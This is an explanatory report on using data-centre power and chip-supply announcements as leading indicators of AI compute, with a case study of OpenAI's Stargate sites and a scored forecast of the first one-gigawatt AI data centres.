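# Data-Centre Power and Chip-Foundry Announcements as Leading Indicators of AI Compute

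## How gigawatts and chip output turn into AI computing power

AI computing power, or compute, is the capacity of specialised chips to do the arithmetic that trains and runs AI systems. The chips work in data centres, which are groups of buildings that house computers and their electrical and cooling equipment. Buildings and chips both take years to prepare, and the companies behind them usually announce their plans long before anything runs. Developers give the planned power capacity of their sites in gigawatts (GW, billions of watts). One gigawatt is roughly the power that a million American homes use. Energy companies announce power plants to supply the sites, and chipmakers announce factories and budgets for new machinery.

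Forecasters use data-centre power and chip-foundry announcements as leading indicators of AI compute. A leading indicator is something observable now that tends to move before the quantity being forecast. Economists watch building permits, for example, because finished houses follow some months later. Leading indicators are useful for compute because companies rarely publish how much of it they are running. Even the research group Epoch AI, which tracks large sites through satellite images, permits and company statements, has incomplete data. Its *Methodology* puts the coverage of its database at 46% of the world's deployed AI compute on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%.

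Capacity figures refer to one of three stages. Capacity is announced when a company has made its plans public, under construction when building work is visible, and operational when chips are powered and running. Years can pass between announcement and operation.

### From a plot of land to live power

A data-centre project starts with land, but news of a land deal is weak evidence that a data centre will be built, because an early deal may commit the developer to very little. The law firm Reed Smith advises buyers to make the purchase conditional on the approvals they need, so they can withdraw if the authorities refuse permission or the site proves unworkable.

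The developer then needs permits, which in the United States typically cover the building, water and air quality, the last because backup diesel generators pollute when they run. People in the industry told ITPro (*The biggest hurdles for data center contruction*) that approvals tend to take months. Respondents to the law firm Foley's *2026 Data Center Survey Report* (2026) most often said that projects break down at the regulatory and permitting step, although about half named energy supply as the greatest obstacle overall. Permit files are also among the best sources of information for outsiders, since an application may list the number of buildings and the number and size of the generators.

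The developer also needs a contract for electricity, and this has become the slow step. Lovely (2026), in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, defines "time to power" as the period from the developer's first request for a connection to the date the utility can deliver the contracted megawatts. During that time, the utility studies the effect of the new load, plans transmission upgrades, buys equipment, builds lines and substations, and obtains its own approvals. The wait was 12 to 18 months in 2022. It now averages four years in the United States, according to a figure Lovely cites from the property company JLL, and a 100-megawatt connection in northern Virginia takes seven. Area Development cites the property company CBRE for two to four years in the main American markets, while Spencer and Singh (2026), in *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, a report of the International Energy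 Agency (IEA), give waits of up to five to ten years in many jurisdictions. These estimates probably differ mostly because waits vary from place to place.

Meanwhile the developer orders equipment. The global average wait is 33 weeks, as Facilities Management Advisor reports from JLL's 2026 outlook, and some developers order up to 24 months ahead. A few essential items take much longer than average. Spencer and Singh put the wait at two to three years for transformers, which change the voltage of the incoming electricity, and around five years for gas turbines. The turbine wait affects on-site generation, the power plants that developers build at data centres to avoid waiting for the grid.

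The building is comparatively quick to construct. Lovely gives 18 to 24 months for the shell in most American markets, and Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) cites the data firm Sightline Climate for typical build times of 12 to 18 months. A developer who starts the shell and requests power on the same day could have a finished building two years before electricity arrives. Lovely therefore tells contractors to confirm a signed power commitment and a delivery date before starting detailed design.

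Inside the shell, workers install cooling, racks of computers and the network that links them. A standard rack of 72 Nvidia chips draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a common non-AI rack, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Air alone cannot remove this much heat, so liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and carries the heat to large chillers or cooling towers outside. This outdoor equipment makes the sites easy to find in satellite images. By default, Epoch AI assumes that a data centre starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, and it postpones the date if images show no cooling or power equipment by then.

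A large campus then opens building by building. Among the American sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power (the electricity the whole site can draw) ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. The 1-year figure was xAI's projection for its own site, Colossus 2.

These times do not add up to a total, because developers run many of the steps in parallel and the finish date depends on the slowest one. Earlier signals give forecasters more warning but less certainty. A press release can give several years' notice of capacity that may never be built. A finished roof gives only about five months' notice, but by then the developer has spent heavily and has little reason to stop. Epoch AI lists a planned site only once construction has started and completion looks reasonably likely, which in practice limits its coverage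 to the next two or three years.

### From a chip factory to a working accelerator

An AI accelerator is a chip, or several chips in one package, that performs the huge numbers of parallel calculations AI requires. The most common type is the graphics processing unit (GPU). Nvidia, the leading designer, does not manufacture its own processors and relies on a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. The most important foundry is Taiwan's TSMC.

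Spencer and Singh estimate that a new chip factory takes about two years to bring into operation. The factory then takes months to build up circuits layer by layer on wafers, thin discs of silicon that each yield many chips. A processor cut from a wafer cannot be used for AI on its own, because it needs a great deal of data nearby and cannot store it all itself. The data is held in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that other manufacturers make in their own factories. Advanced packaging, such as TSMC's CoWoS, joins the processor and the memory into one accelerator.

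A shortage at any of these steps can hold back the rest. Spencer and Singh write that packaging capacity was a limit in 2025 and that memory became one too from the second half of that year. They attribute the memory shortage to accelerators' growing use of memory. Leading systems had less than 150 gigabytes of HBM in 2023 and should have more than 1,000 by 2027, and each gigabyte of HBM takes up three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of conventional memory. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and by late 2025 inventories had shrunk from almost four months' supply to around three weeks'. Because new memory factories take about two years to build, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* forecasts that the shortage will last at least until the end of 2027. *The IEA Weighs in*, a summary of that report by the newsletter currentclimatedp,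 lists a lead time of one to two years for high-end memory.

A finished accelerator can start running quickly if a powered building is ready for it. Epoch AI assumes a lag of one quarter between the sale of a chip and its deployment. Chip sales therefore lead deployment by about three months, whereas a foundry's decision to build a factory comes two years or more before the first chips.

### Three ways for the indicator to fail

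Some planned data centres are cancelled, scaled back, blocked or delayed. Hsiao (2026), in *AI's bottleneck has shifted from chips to infrastructure*, reports the cancellation of Digital Gateway, a project that the developer QTS had planned in Virginia. Another developer, Crusoe, cut its plans for the Goodnight site in Texas from seven buildings to as few as three or four. Spencer and Singh cite a count by the monitoring group Data Center Watch of 20 American projects, with an estimated $98 billion of investment, that were blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025.

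Other projects finish late. Slippage is the time between the date a company first promised and the date the capacity starts running. The realisation rate is the share of announced capacity that is running by the promised date. If a company promises 1 GW for January, has 0.6 GW running by then and completes the rest in July, the realisation rate is 60% and the remaining 0.4 GW has a slippage of six months. Moderate slippage is normal. In 2025, more than half of the projects in JLL's outlook had construction delays of three months or more.

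The third failure is that the number in the announcement measures something other than what the reader supposes. It is harder to notice because it can occur even when the developer has kept every promise. Dates can mislead in this way. The developer Vantage gave late 2026 for the first building of its campus in Shackelford County, Texas, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) points out that this is when the tenant receives the building, and the chips start work later. Epoch AI also found that some companies count a site as "operational" from the day it first draws power, and others from the day the computers come online. A headline may also pair the capacity of a whole campus with the opening date of its first phase. Epoch AI's November 2025 forecast for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin put full operation eighteen months after the first phase.

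### Facility power and IT power

Power figures cause even more confusion than dates because companies quote either facility power or IT power, often without saying which. Facility power is the electricity a whole data centre can draw, including cooling and losses. IT power is the part that reaches the computing equipment.

The gap between them is easiest to follow from the chip outwards. Epoch AI worked through it with the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 systems. For every watt that the GPUs draw, the server around them draws 1.53 watts, because it also contains ordinary processors and communication links. Switches and management machines outside the servers raise the total by a factor of 1.14, which gives the IT power. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply it by a further 1.4, which gives the facility power:

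1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 ≈ 2.44

So of each watt of facility power in such a data centre, the computing equipment receives about 71% and the GPUs themselves about 41%.

The last factor, facility power divided by IT power at full load, is the peak power usage effectiveness (peak PUE). It varies with climate, cooling method and owner. Epoch AI uses defaults of 1.2 for hyperscalers (the few companies, such as Amazon and Google, that run computing sites on the largest scale) and 1.4 for everyone else. Operators prefer to publish an annual average, which is lower because it includes cool days. Google's average for 2025 was 1.09. A forecaster who multiplied a site's IT power by that average would underestimate the power connection the site needs on a hot afternoon.

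Mixing IT power and facility power can distort comparisons between data centres. The 1.4 GW that Vantage reports for its planned campus in Shackelford County, Texas, is IT power. Epoch AI estimates the campus's facility power at about 2 GW, after allowing for hot summers and a closed-loop cooling system that saves water but uses more electricity. OpenAI's site in Abilene, also in Texas, has a projected facility power of 1.2 GW. Shackelford is therefore about two-thirds larger by facility power, but would appear only a sixth larger if its IT power were compared with Abilene's facility power.

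The 99 AI data centres in Epoch AI's database have a combined IT power of 15.7 GW, but their facility power is 20% to 50% higher, or between 19 and 24 GW. Cost per gigawatt also depends on which measure is used. Epoch AI's model puts the capital cost of a data centre at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, but typically at $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power.

The IEA notes that operators often request a larger grid connection than they need at first, then fill the buildings with servers over time. The megawatts in a utility contract can therefore exceed both the facility power and the IT power of the equipment that is running.

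### Converting power into compute

Gigawatts measure an input. To compare sites by what they can compute, Epoch AI counts in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that can perform at most about 2 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second. Given the facility power of a site, the conversion is a single division:

H100-equivalents = facility power ÷ facility power per H100-equivalent

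According to Epoch AI's April 2026 figures, the data centre in Shackelford County would have more than four times the compute of the earlier one in Abilene, with less than twice the power. Abilene, which was about half operational that month, has a projected facility power of 1.2 GW and would host about 1.0 million H100-equivalents, or 1.2 kilowatts (kW) for each. Shackelford County, which was under construction and had no chips running, has a planned facility power of 2.0 GW and would host about 4.2 million H100-equivalents, or 0.48 kW for each.

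The reason is that newer chips do more calculations per watt, and the two sites will hold chips from different years. Crusoe, which is building the Abilene site, disclosed that each building would hold 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, so the eight buildings would hold 400,000. Dividing the site's million H100-equivalents by 400,000 gives about 2.5 H100s per Blackwell. Epoch AI puts the facility power of each building at 147 megawatts, or 2.9 kW per Blackwell, including its share of cooling and other overhead. Dividing 2.9 kW by 2.5 gives the 1.2 kW per H100-equivalent.

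Epoch AI's figure for the chips at Shackelford is a guess, based on the site's planned power and the assumption that the energy efficiency of leading AI hardware will keep improving as it has in the past. The projected completion dates of the two sites are a little over two years apart, so going from 1.2 to 0.48 kW per H100-equivalent would mean a gain of roughly 50% a year. This somewhat overstates the assumed gain, because Abilene's first two buildings were probably already running in September 2025. Counted from then, the gain is about a third a year. Either rate may turn out wrong. If the chips at Shackelford were no more efficient than Abilene's, 2.0 GW would host only about 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

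The calculation is therefore most sensitive to the choice of divisor. Confusing IT power with facility power changes the answer by a factor of about 1.4 in this case, and using the wrong chip generation changes it by a factor of 2.5. Using an old average causes an even larger error. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the major manufacturers as of 2025 would need about 30 GW including overheads. Those chips amounted to about 20 million H100-equivalents, which gives 1.5 kW per H100-equivalent. Applying that figure to a site due in 2028 would underestimate its compute by two-thirds.

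Developers generally fill a building with the chips on sale shortly before it opens, so a site that opens a year late may have newer chips and more compute than its owner first planned. The owner still loses a year's use of the site, and the power forecast for that year is wrong. But the eventual shortfall in compute is smaller than expected from the shortfall in gigawatts, and there may be none. This doesn't apply to a company that has already bought its chips and must keep them in storage.

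The inputs also contain errors. Epoch AI's six sources for the facility power of an Abilene building gave figures from 139 to 190 megawatts, and the highest would put the whole site at 1.5 GW instead of 1.2. Where the group has to infer IT power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, it expects its estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. The H100-equivalent is a simplification, based only on the highest speed on a chip's data sheet for one kind of arithmetic. It leaves out memory, the network between chips and the hours a chip stands idle, so two sites with the same count may do quite different amounts of useful work. It is still a much better way to add up different kinds of chips than counting them one by one.

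### Why the scarcer input sets the pace

AI computing requires both chips and powered buildings to run them. The compute that comes into use in a given period therefore cannot exceed the H100-equivalents in the chips delivered or the H100-equivalents that newly powered buildings can hold, whichever is smaller. A Stanford course page makes the same point by describing a chain in which usable compute grows only as fast as the weakest link.

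Suppose that in one year developers complete enough powered space for 10 million H100-equivalents, while foundries and memory makers deliver chips worth 7 million. At most 7 million H100-equivalents from that year's output can go into service, so a forecast based on power announcements would be more than 40% too high even if every building opened on time. If the numbers were reversed, the forecast based on chip output would be too high instead. Some of the surplus carries over to later years, since chips can be stored and buildings can stay empty until chips arrive, although stored chips lose value as better ones are released.

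The scarcer input has changed within months. In remarks collected by the investor Tunguz, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February 2025 that the company was out of GPUs. By October, Microsoft lacked buildings with power ready, and Satya Nadella said it had "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", a remark TechRadar also reported. Yet memory began to limit the production of AI servers worldwide in the second half of that year. A company with a large allocation of chips may run out of power while its competitors are still waiting for chips, so one executive's remark is poor evidence about the industry as a whole.

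The memory shortage sets a rough global ceiling on new AI servers. Spencer and Singh cite analysts' estimates that current HBM production can support at most around 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. That figure covers only server power. Multiplying it by 1.14 for other IT equipment and by 1.2 to 1.4 for cooling and losses gives about 34 to 40 GW of new facility power a year, which can be compared with announced sites. If developers plan to open more AI capacity than that in 2027, they cannot fill all of it with new chips that year, however quickly utilities connect the sites.

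The IEA bases its forecast of data-centre electricity use on industry projections of server shipments. It trusts lists of proposed projects much less, and Spencer and Singh call project pipelines alone "not a reliable indicator of future demand", because developers may complete only a limited and uncertain share of them. Relying on shipments is sensible only while memory chips are in short supply. If new memory factories opened in 2028 while grid connections still took four years or more, shipments would overstate growth, and forecasters would have to go back to counting data centres that have power.

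## What Stargate announced and what was built

Stargate is OpenAI's programme for building AI data centres in the United States. OpenAI launched it at the White House in January 2025 with the cloud company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank, and the partners committed $500 billion and 10 GW. Many of their later promises had dates, and outsiders can check several of these promises against satellite images, building permits and Oracle's remarks to investors. In early December 2026, the only Stargate campus known to be running was in Abilene, Texas, with an estimated 824 MW of IT power.

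### Four announcements and what they counted

In September 2025 the partners named five more sites, which brought Stargate to "nearly 7 gigawatts of planned capacity" and over $400 billion of investment over three years (OpenAI, 2025). The total was supposed to include Abilene and some projects with CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computers. But three new sites with Oracle and a "potential" 600 MW expansion at Abilene could deliver over 5.5 GW, and two sites with SoftBank could reach 1.5 GW. Those add up to over 7 GW without the original Abilene campus or CoreWeave. OpenAI didn't say whether it meant facility power or IT power, and some of the parts were upper limits ("can scale to"), so the total and the sum of the parts may not measure the same thing.

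The September announcement also said the partners were on a path to "securing" the full 10 GW by the end of 2025, but they missed that date. In January 2026 OpenAI's *Stargate Community* described the programme as "well beyond halfway" to 10 GW in planned capacity. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (29 April 2026) reported that the company had passed 10 GW and had added more than 3 GW in the previous 90 days. Those figures imply a total of roughly 7 GW in late January, little changed since September. OpenAI therefore passed 10 GW up to four months after the date it gave in September 2025, but years before the 2029 deadline it cited in April.

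The 10 GW was largely contracted capacity. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports that 2 GW of the last 3 GW came from an agreement with Amazon. OpenAI had also widened what it counted as Stargate, which made the target easier to reach. According to heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers*, OpenAI was already using the name in mid-2025 for sites it planned with Oracle outside the joint venture with SoftBank. In the month OpenAI declared the goal met, Oracle put the operational capacity at Abilene at 200 MW, about 2% of 10 GW. The 200 MW was not all the compute OpenAI had, since some of the contracted capacity may have been running in other companies' data centres.

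The fourth announcement covered a single site, far larger than any earlier one. In August 2026 OpenAI leased a campus in Pike County, Ohio, from SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary that builds data centres and power plants. Headlines gave its size as 10 GW, while OpenAI (2026) gave about 8 GW. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026), a notice from SB Energy's law firm, shows that both figures are right, because the data centre is 10 GW and OpenAI will use 8 GW of IT power. OpenAI expects the first 800 MW in 2028 and expects construction to end in 2032. It will pay only as SB Energy completes capacity, and the project still depends on permits, environmental reviews and financing.

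Nvidia has taken on much of the risk. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia will cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandons the lease and nobody else takes it. If SB Energy then has to sell the site, Nvidia could owe up to $105 billion. The guarantee makes it more likely that SB Energy can borrow and build, but it doesn't make the dates more certain.

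This campus also shows how easily press releases lead to double counting. Five months before the lease, the US Department of Energy had announced a 10 GW data centre and up to 10 GW of new power generation at the same site (Newsday, 2026). A forecaster who added up the headline figures could have counted the campus as 20 or even 30 GW.

The table sets each announcement beside Epoch AI's estimate of the IT power running at Abilene at the time.

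| Announcement | Headline figure | What it counted | Running at Abilene |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $500 billion, 10 GW | Intended investment and capacity | None |
| September 2025 | Nearly 7 GW | Planned capacity | About 103 MW |
| April 2026 | Over 10 GW | Secured capacity, largely contracts | 206 MW |
| August 2026 | 10 GW | One campus, leased and still to be built | 412 MW |

### Abilene, building by building

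Work at Abilene began well before the White House event. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a history of the site based on images, permits and company statements, shows workers clearing land on 31 May 2024. Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy and data-centre projects, reports in *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* that the developer, Crusoe, applied for a permit to build a 360 MW power plant there about five months before the launch. Anyone reading Texas permit files could therefore have learned of the site before the announcement.

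Crusoe started building the first two of eight buildings in September 2024 and declared the first phase live a year later. Cleanview treats both buildings as operational from then, and had never measured a faster project. Epoch AI accepts that date only for Building 1. An image from 26 September 2025 still showed trucks and construction equipment around Building 2, and Epoch AI dates that building's full operation to 24 December, the completion date in a state filing. Each building has 103 MW of IT power, so by Epoch AI's dates, half of the first phase's capacity became fully operational three months after Crusoe's announcement.

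The campus then went offline for days at a time during the winter because of problems with power and cooling equipment, according to Cleanview, citing reporting by The Information. Trackers normally count a building as operational from the day it is ready, even if it later goes offline, so such outages do not appear in capacity figures.

Buildings 3 and 4 were late. Crusoe started building them in March 2025, and its permits listed March 2026 as the completion date. They looked finished from above on 24 March, but a month later Oracle gave a figure of 200 MW, which matched the first two buildings alone. Epoch AI estimates that Buildings 3 and 4 started running around 23 May, while Cleanview cites a Crusoe press release as evidence that they were still offline in June.

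Oracle's delivery figures help settle the difference. Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* reports from Oracle's September earnings call that the company delivered 131,000 GPUs at Abilene in its first fiscal quarter (June to August), 1.9 times as many as in the quarter before. That implies about 69,000 from March to May, enough to fill one building and part of another at Crusoe's figure of 50,000 per building. Epoch AI's date is therefore probably a little early for at least one of the two buildings, and the delay was between two and five months.

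The pace then picked up. The two quarters together come to 200,000 GPUs, enough to fill four buildings. On 10 September Oracle said it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW.

Epoch AI estimates that Buildings 7 and 8 started running on 1 November, which would bring the campus to its full 824 MW, but Oracle has not confirmed this. In images, Building 8 looked roughly the same in March 2026 as Building 3 had the previous September, so Epoch AI assumed it would take the same seven months to start running. But Epoch AI's timeline now has Building 3 starting in late May, eight months after the September image. The same method would then put Building 8's start in late November, or later if Cleanview is right that Building 3 started in June.

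Any of these dates would meet the most recent public deadline, the end of 2026. The Associated Press reported in March 2026, in a story carried by Newsday, that Crusoe was due to complete the remaining six buildings by then. Abilene is thus a few months behind the dates in some of its permits but close to the schedule its developer gave the press. OpenAI is also using the site as it intended, having trained GPT-5.5 there and, according to Oracle, GPT-6 Astra.

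### The expansion that changed hands

The September 2025 total included a 600 MW expansion that OpenAI called "potential", though Fortune (2025) wrote that it "will draw 600 megawatts". OpenAI dropped the plan in March 2026. Sachin Katti, its head of compute infrastructure, wrote in a post quoted by The Republic that the company had considered expanding the campus "but ultimately chose to put that additional capacity in other locations". Bloomberg attributed the decision to stalled financing talks and changes in OpenAI's needs, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft snaps up Texas data center that Oracle and OpenAI left behind*. Oracle called reports of delays at Abilene inaccurate.

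Before the end of March, Fortune (2026) reported that Crusoe would build two buildings and a power plant at the site for Microsoft. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* reports that Nvidia and Meta had also shown interest. In July it listed the project as under construction and projected 672 MW of IT power for the last quarter of 2027. Other reports put the capacity at 700 or 900 MW. They probably define capacity differently, since 672 MW of IT power would need about 900 MW of facility power at normal overheads.

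OpenAI gave up more compute than the power figures suggest. Epoch AI expects the expansion to hold about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, compared with 1.0 million on the whole original campus, because the expansion will use newer chips.

OpenAI's withdrawal should have lowered forecasts of its own compute but changed forecasts of total AI compute very little, because the same developer was going to build on the same land for another large buyer of AI chips. The total could even rise if OpenAI puts the capacity elsewhere, but only if nobody else would have used the replacement site and there are enough chips to fill both. During a chip shortage, Microsoft might install accelerators at Abilene that it would otherwise have installed somewhere else.

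Counting sites therefore gives a better forecast of total compute than counting company programmes. In a list organised by company, the Abilene expansion appears as a cancellation for OpenAI and a new project for Microsoft. Similarly, if Amazon supplies 2 GW of OpenAI's 10 GW from data centres that also appear in Amazon's plans, adding the two companies' totals counts that capacity twice.

Not every cancellation is so harmless. Crusoe found a new tenant within weeks because several companies wanted powered land in Texas and OpenAI's reasons for leaving had little to do with the site. OpenAI also paused a project in the United Kingdom because of high energy costs. Another tenant would face the same costs, so that capacity is more likely to be lost or postponed. A fall in demand for AI would have a similar effect everywhere, since fewer companies would be waiting to take over abandoned plans.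 When a company withdraws, a forecaster therefore needs to find out whether its reasons were its own or would also deter other tenants.

### Lordstown and Milam County

The most specific promises of September 2025 were for the two SoftBank sites. SoftBank had broken ground on a data centre in Lordstown, Ohio, that was "on track to be operational next year". That site and a "fast-build" site in Milam County, Texas, could together scale to 1.5 GW within 18 months, or by late March 2027.

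Lordstown has almost certainly missed its date, at least as a large data centre. Epoch AI found some cleared land but no large-scale data-centre construction in a satellite image from 27 February 2026. Bisnow's *OpenAI Identifies 5 New Data Center Sites For $500B Stargate Venture* had described the project as the conversion of a former General Motors car plant, and satellite images can't show work under an existing roof. But a large AI data centre also needs outdoor cooling equipment. Epoch AI concluded that the site was mainly a factory for servers and data-centre equipment, that any data centre there would probably have no more than 0.3 GW of facility power, and that its completion date was unknown. Lordstown has since banned future data centres.

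Abilene's first building took 16 months from land clearing to full operation. Epoch AI dates the start of construction at Lordstown to the last quarter of 2025, so a project that matched Abilene's pace would have opened between February and April 2027. SB Energy's share prospectus is weak evidence in the same direction. *SEC filings show that SB Energy is constructing a data center* (Four Points News, 2026) reports that the prospectus names three data-centre campuses. Lordstown is not among them, but SoftBank may be developing it through another subsidiary.

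The Milam County site is under construction, but its completion date is uncertain. OpenAI signed 15-year leases for two buildings there in January 2026, and OpenAI and SoftBank each invested $500 million in SB Energy, which owns them. The first building covers about 549,000 square feet and contains four data halls. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2026) lists the building's completion date as 15 October 2026. The data-centre directory Baxtel still listed the site as under construction in November. SB Energy may still have met the October date, which, like Vantage's date for Shackelford County, covers only the building.

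In April 2026 Epoch AI projected that the whole Milam site, with 1.2 GW of facility power, would be complete in the last quarter of 2028, which would be a slippage of about 21 months. The projection is based more on a rule of thumb than on any sign of trouble. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* explains that earlier projects took a median of 2 to 2.5 years from land clearing to 1 GW. Workers started clearing the Milam site in September 2025, so that would mean completion around January 2028. Epoch AI then added a year because delays are more common than early finishes and because it had few examples. Without the extra year, the slippage would be nine months.

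Neither date is compatible with 1.5 GW at the two sites by March 2027. In July 2026 Milam had no IT power online. Even if its first building opens this winter, SB Energy would still have to finish the second, OpenAI, the tenant, would have to get working chips into both within a few months, and Lordstown would have to supply the remaining 0.3 GW. OpenAI could say that "can scale to" was not a promise of the full amount, but a forecast of 1.5 GW for early 2027 would be too high by most or all of that figure.

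### Late or on course at the end of 2026

Stargate is behind on its near-term dates. OpenAI secured its 10 GW after its own deadline, Buildings 3 and 4 at Abilene ran past their permit dates, there is little sign of a data centre at Lordstown, and Milam will probably miss its target by nine months or more. According to Cleanview, Amazon reached 1 GW at its Indiana site for the AI company Anthropic in March 2026, when Abilene had a fifth of that. Abilene was also expensive. Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, put the cost at $19.2 billion per gigawatt including gas plants, compared with a typical $9 billion to $11 billion for an empty building with power.

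There is a case that the programme is broadly on course for its 2029 deadline. Abilene is nearly or fully complete about two and a half years after land clearing, which is normal for a campus of its size. Epoch AI found active development at all seven original sites in April and judged that there was enough time to finish them by 2029. Contractors placed the last structural beam on the first building of the New Mexico campus in October, and Oracle described Shackelford County as "progressing well". Most of these sites never had a public completion date in 2026, so the fact that they are not running yet is not evidence of delay.

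In April, Epoch AI projected that five sites with a combined facility power of 8.1 GW would all be completed in the fourth quarter of 2028. Stargate added roughly 0.9 GW in 2026, all of it at Abilene, assuming Buildings 7 and 8 are running. To finish the five sites on time, it would have to add about 4 GW a year in 2027 and 2028, more than four times as much as in 2026.

Oracle's recent deliveries make that more plausible than it sounds. The company is to own the chips at four of the five sites, which account for 6.9 GW. It delivered 850 MW to all its customers in about one quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as in the quarter before. At that rate, it would deliver 3.4 GW in a year, close to the pace the four sites need. But nearly all of it would have to go to OpenAI, and by the GPU count, Abilene received only about a third of the 850 MW, some 270 MW. Oracle also had negative free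 cash flow of nearly $5.4 billion in that quarter and sold $20 billion of new shares. The programme can still meet its 2029 goal, but only if Oracle and its partners keep building at a rate they have reached once and can pay for it.

Politics has made new sites harder to develop. *OpenAI forced to delay plans for $20B data center in Georgia* (Skibell, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had to postpone a project near the Georgia coast, and in November three residents of Effingham County, Georgia, sued the company over a planned 3.2 GW campus. San Angelo LIVE!'s *Abbott Says OpenAI Commits to Comply with Texas Data Center Standards* (2026) describes an agreement between OpenAI and the governor of Texas on rules for development there. Texas now has a moratorium on new data-centre approvals, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion*.

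After voters rejected data centres in many local ballots in the November elections, Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) reported that OpenAI was discussing lower expectations for its 2027 capacity. Reuters' *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep* (2026) reported that the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the same day that it would keep investing to meet demand. The two accounts are compatible because Friar did not commit to a 2027 figure. Gioino's *The midterms didn't stop the AI buildout. They simply repriced it* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also promised to pay its own power costs and post financial guarantees. These pledges raise the price of a new campus but may make approval easier.

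If OpenAI lowers its 2027 figure, the elections are unlikely to be the main reason. A large building due to run in 2027 must already be well under construction, so restrictions on new approvals will mostly reduce capacity from 2028 onwards. They could still affect 2027 capacity at sites that are under construction but need a permit for a power plant or pipeline. Slow construction at Milam or a late handover at Shackelford would affect 2027 much more directly. OpenAI has meanwhile kept signing contracts with other suppliers. On 17 November, the cloud company TensorWave announced a six-year agreement to provide OpenAI with 457 MW at several American sites.

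After the election, OpenAI promised to stop using non-disclosure agreements with public officials when it discusses future sites. Forecasters may then learn of a campus earlier, from local records and council meetings while OpenAI is still negotiating for it, but they would also see more proposals that never go ahead.

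## A dated forecast of the first one-gigawatt AI data centres, scored

Stargate's dates came from the companies building it. On 4 November 2025 Epoch AI published an outsider's dates for the first American AI data centres to pass 1 GW of facility power. It named five sites:

- Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana (January 2026)
- Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI (February)
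- Microsoft's campus in Fayetteville, Georgia (March, marked as borderline)
- Meta's Prometheus in New Albany, Ohio (May)
- OpenAI's campus in Abilene (July)

By early December 2026 three of the five had probably passed 1 GW, all of them late.

### Slippage at the five sites

Epoch AI's site pages now give IT power, while the forecast was for facility power. The table converts the current figures using Epoch AI's default multipliers, 1.2 for the Amazon, Microsoft and Meta sites and 1.4 for the other two. New Carlisle, for example, had 626 MW of IT power in December 2025, or 0.75 GW of facility power, and 910 MW on 23 March 2026, or 1.09 GW. Slippage here is the delay after the forecast month, not after a company's promised date.

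| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Reached, or latest estimate | Slippage | Land clearing to 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 | 2 months | 2.1 years |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | By mid-June 2026 | Up to 4 months | 1.3 years |
| Fayetteville | March 2026 | No date; 0.76 GW operational | 9 months so far | Over 3.6 years |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | July 2027 (projected) | 14 months | 5.2 years |
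| Abilene | July 2026 | November 2026 (unconfirmed) | 4 months | 2.4 years |

The New Carlisle date has the best support, because Cleanview's own satellite analysis also put the crossing in March 2026. However, *Data Centers 2026*, from the newsletter Data Center Richness, notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked the site only fourth. The newsletter also describes Epoch AI's threshold as 1 GW of IT power, although Epoch AI defines it as facility power. New Carlisle did not pass 1 GW of IT power until October.

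Colossus 2 grew from 0.69 GW on 6 April to 1.32 GW on 15 June, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, so it passed 1 GW between those dates. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* counted about 59 gas turbines with 1.3 GW of generating capacity in mid-May, when the site had no grid power. The site may therefore have passed 1 GW in May, but turbines can be installed before the computers they will supply.

Fayetteville differs from the forecast more in size than in timing. Its first two buildings started operating in October 2025, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Microsoft's newest AI superfactory opens at sprawling Fayetteville campus* (2025) also reported, and the other two followed in June 2026. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* gives all four a combined 636 MW of IT power and projects no further growth. Even multiplied by 1.4, that is only 0.89 GW. Two more buildings are under construction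 on the campus, but Epoch AI doesn't know whether Microsoft will be the tenant. The site may therefore never reach 1 GW as a Microsoft data centre, and the original forecast probably overestimated its buildings.

Prometheus is the latest of the five and the most sensitive to the conversion. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* projects 740 MW of IT power in January 2027 and 868 MW in July. With a multiplier of 1.2, the site passes 1 GW in July. With 1.4, it does so in January, which would cut the slippage to eight months. The higher multiplier is plausible for part of the campus, since Meta uses several buildings owned by the developers QTS and Vantage. New Carlisle and Colossus 2 pass 1 GW on the same dates with any multiplier from 1.1 to 1.4.

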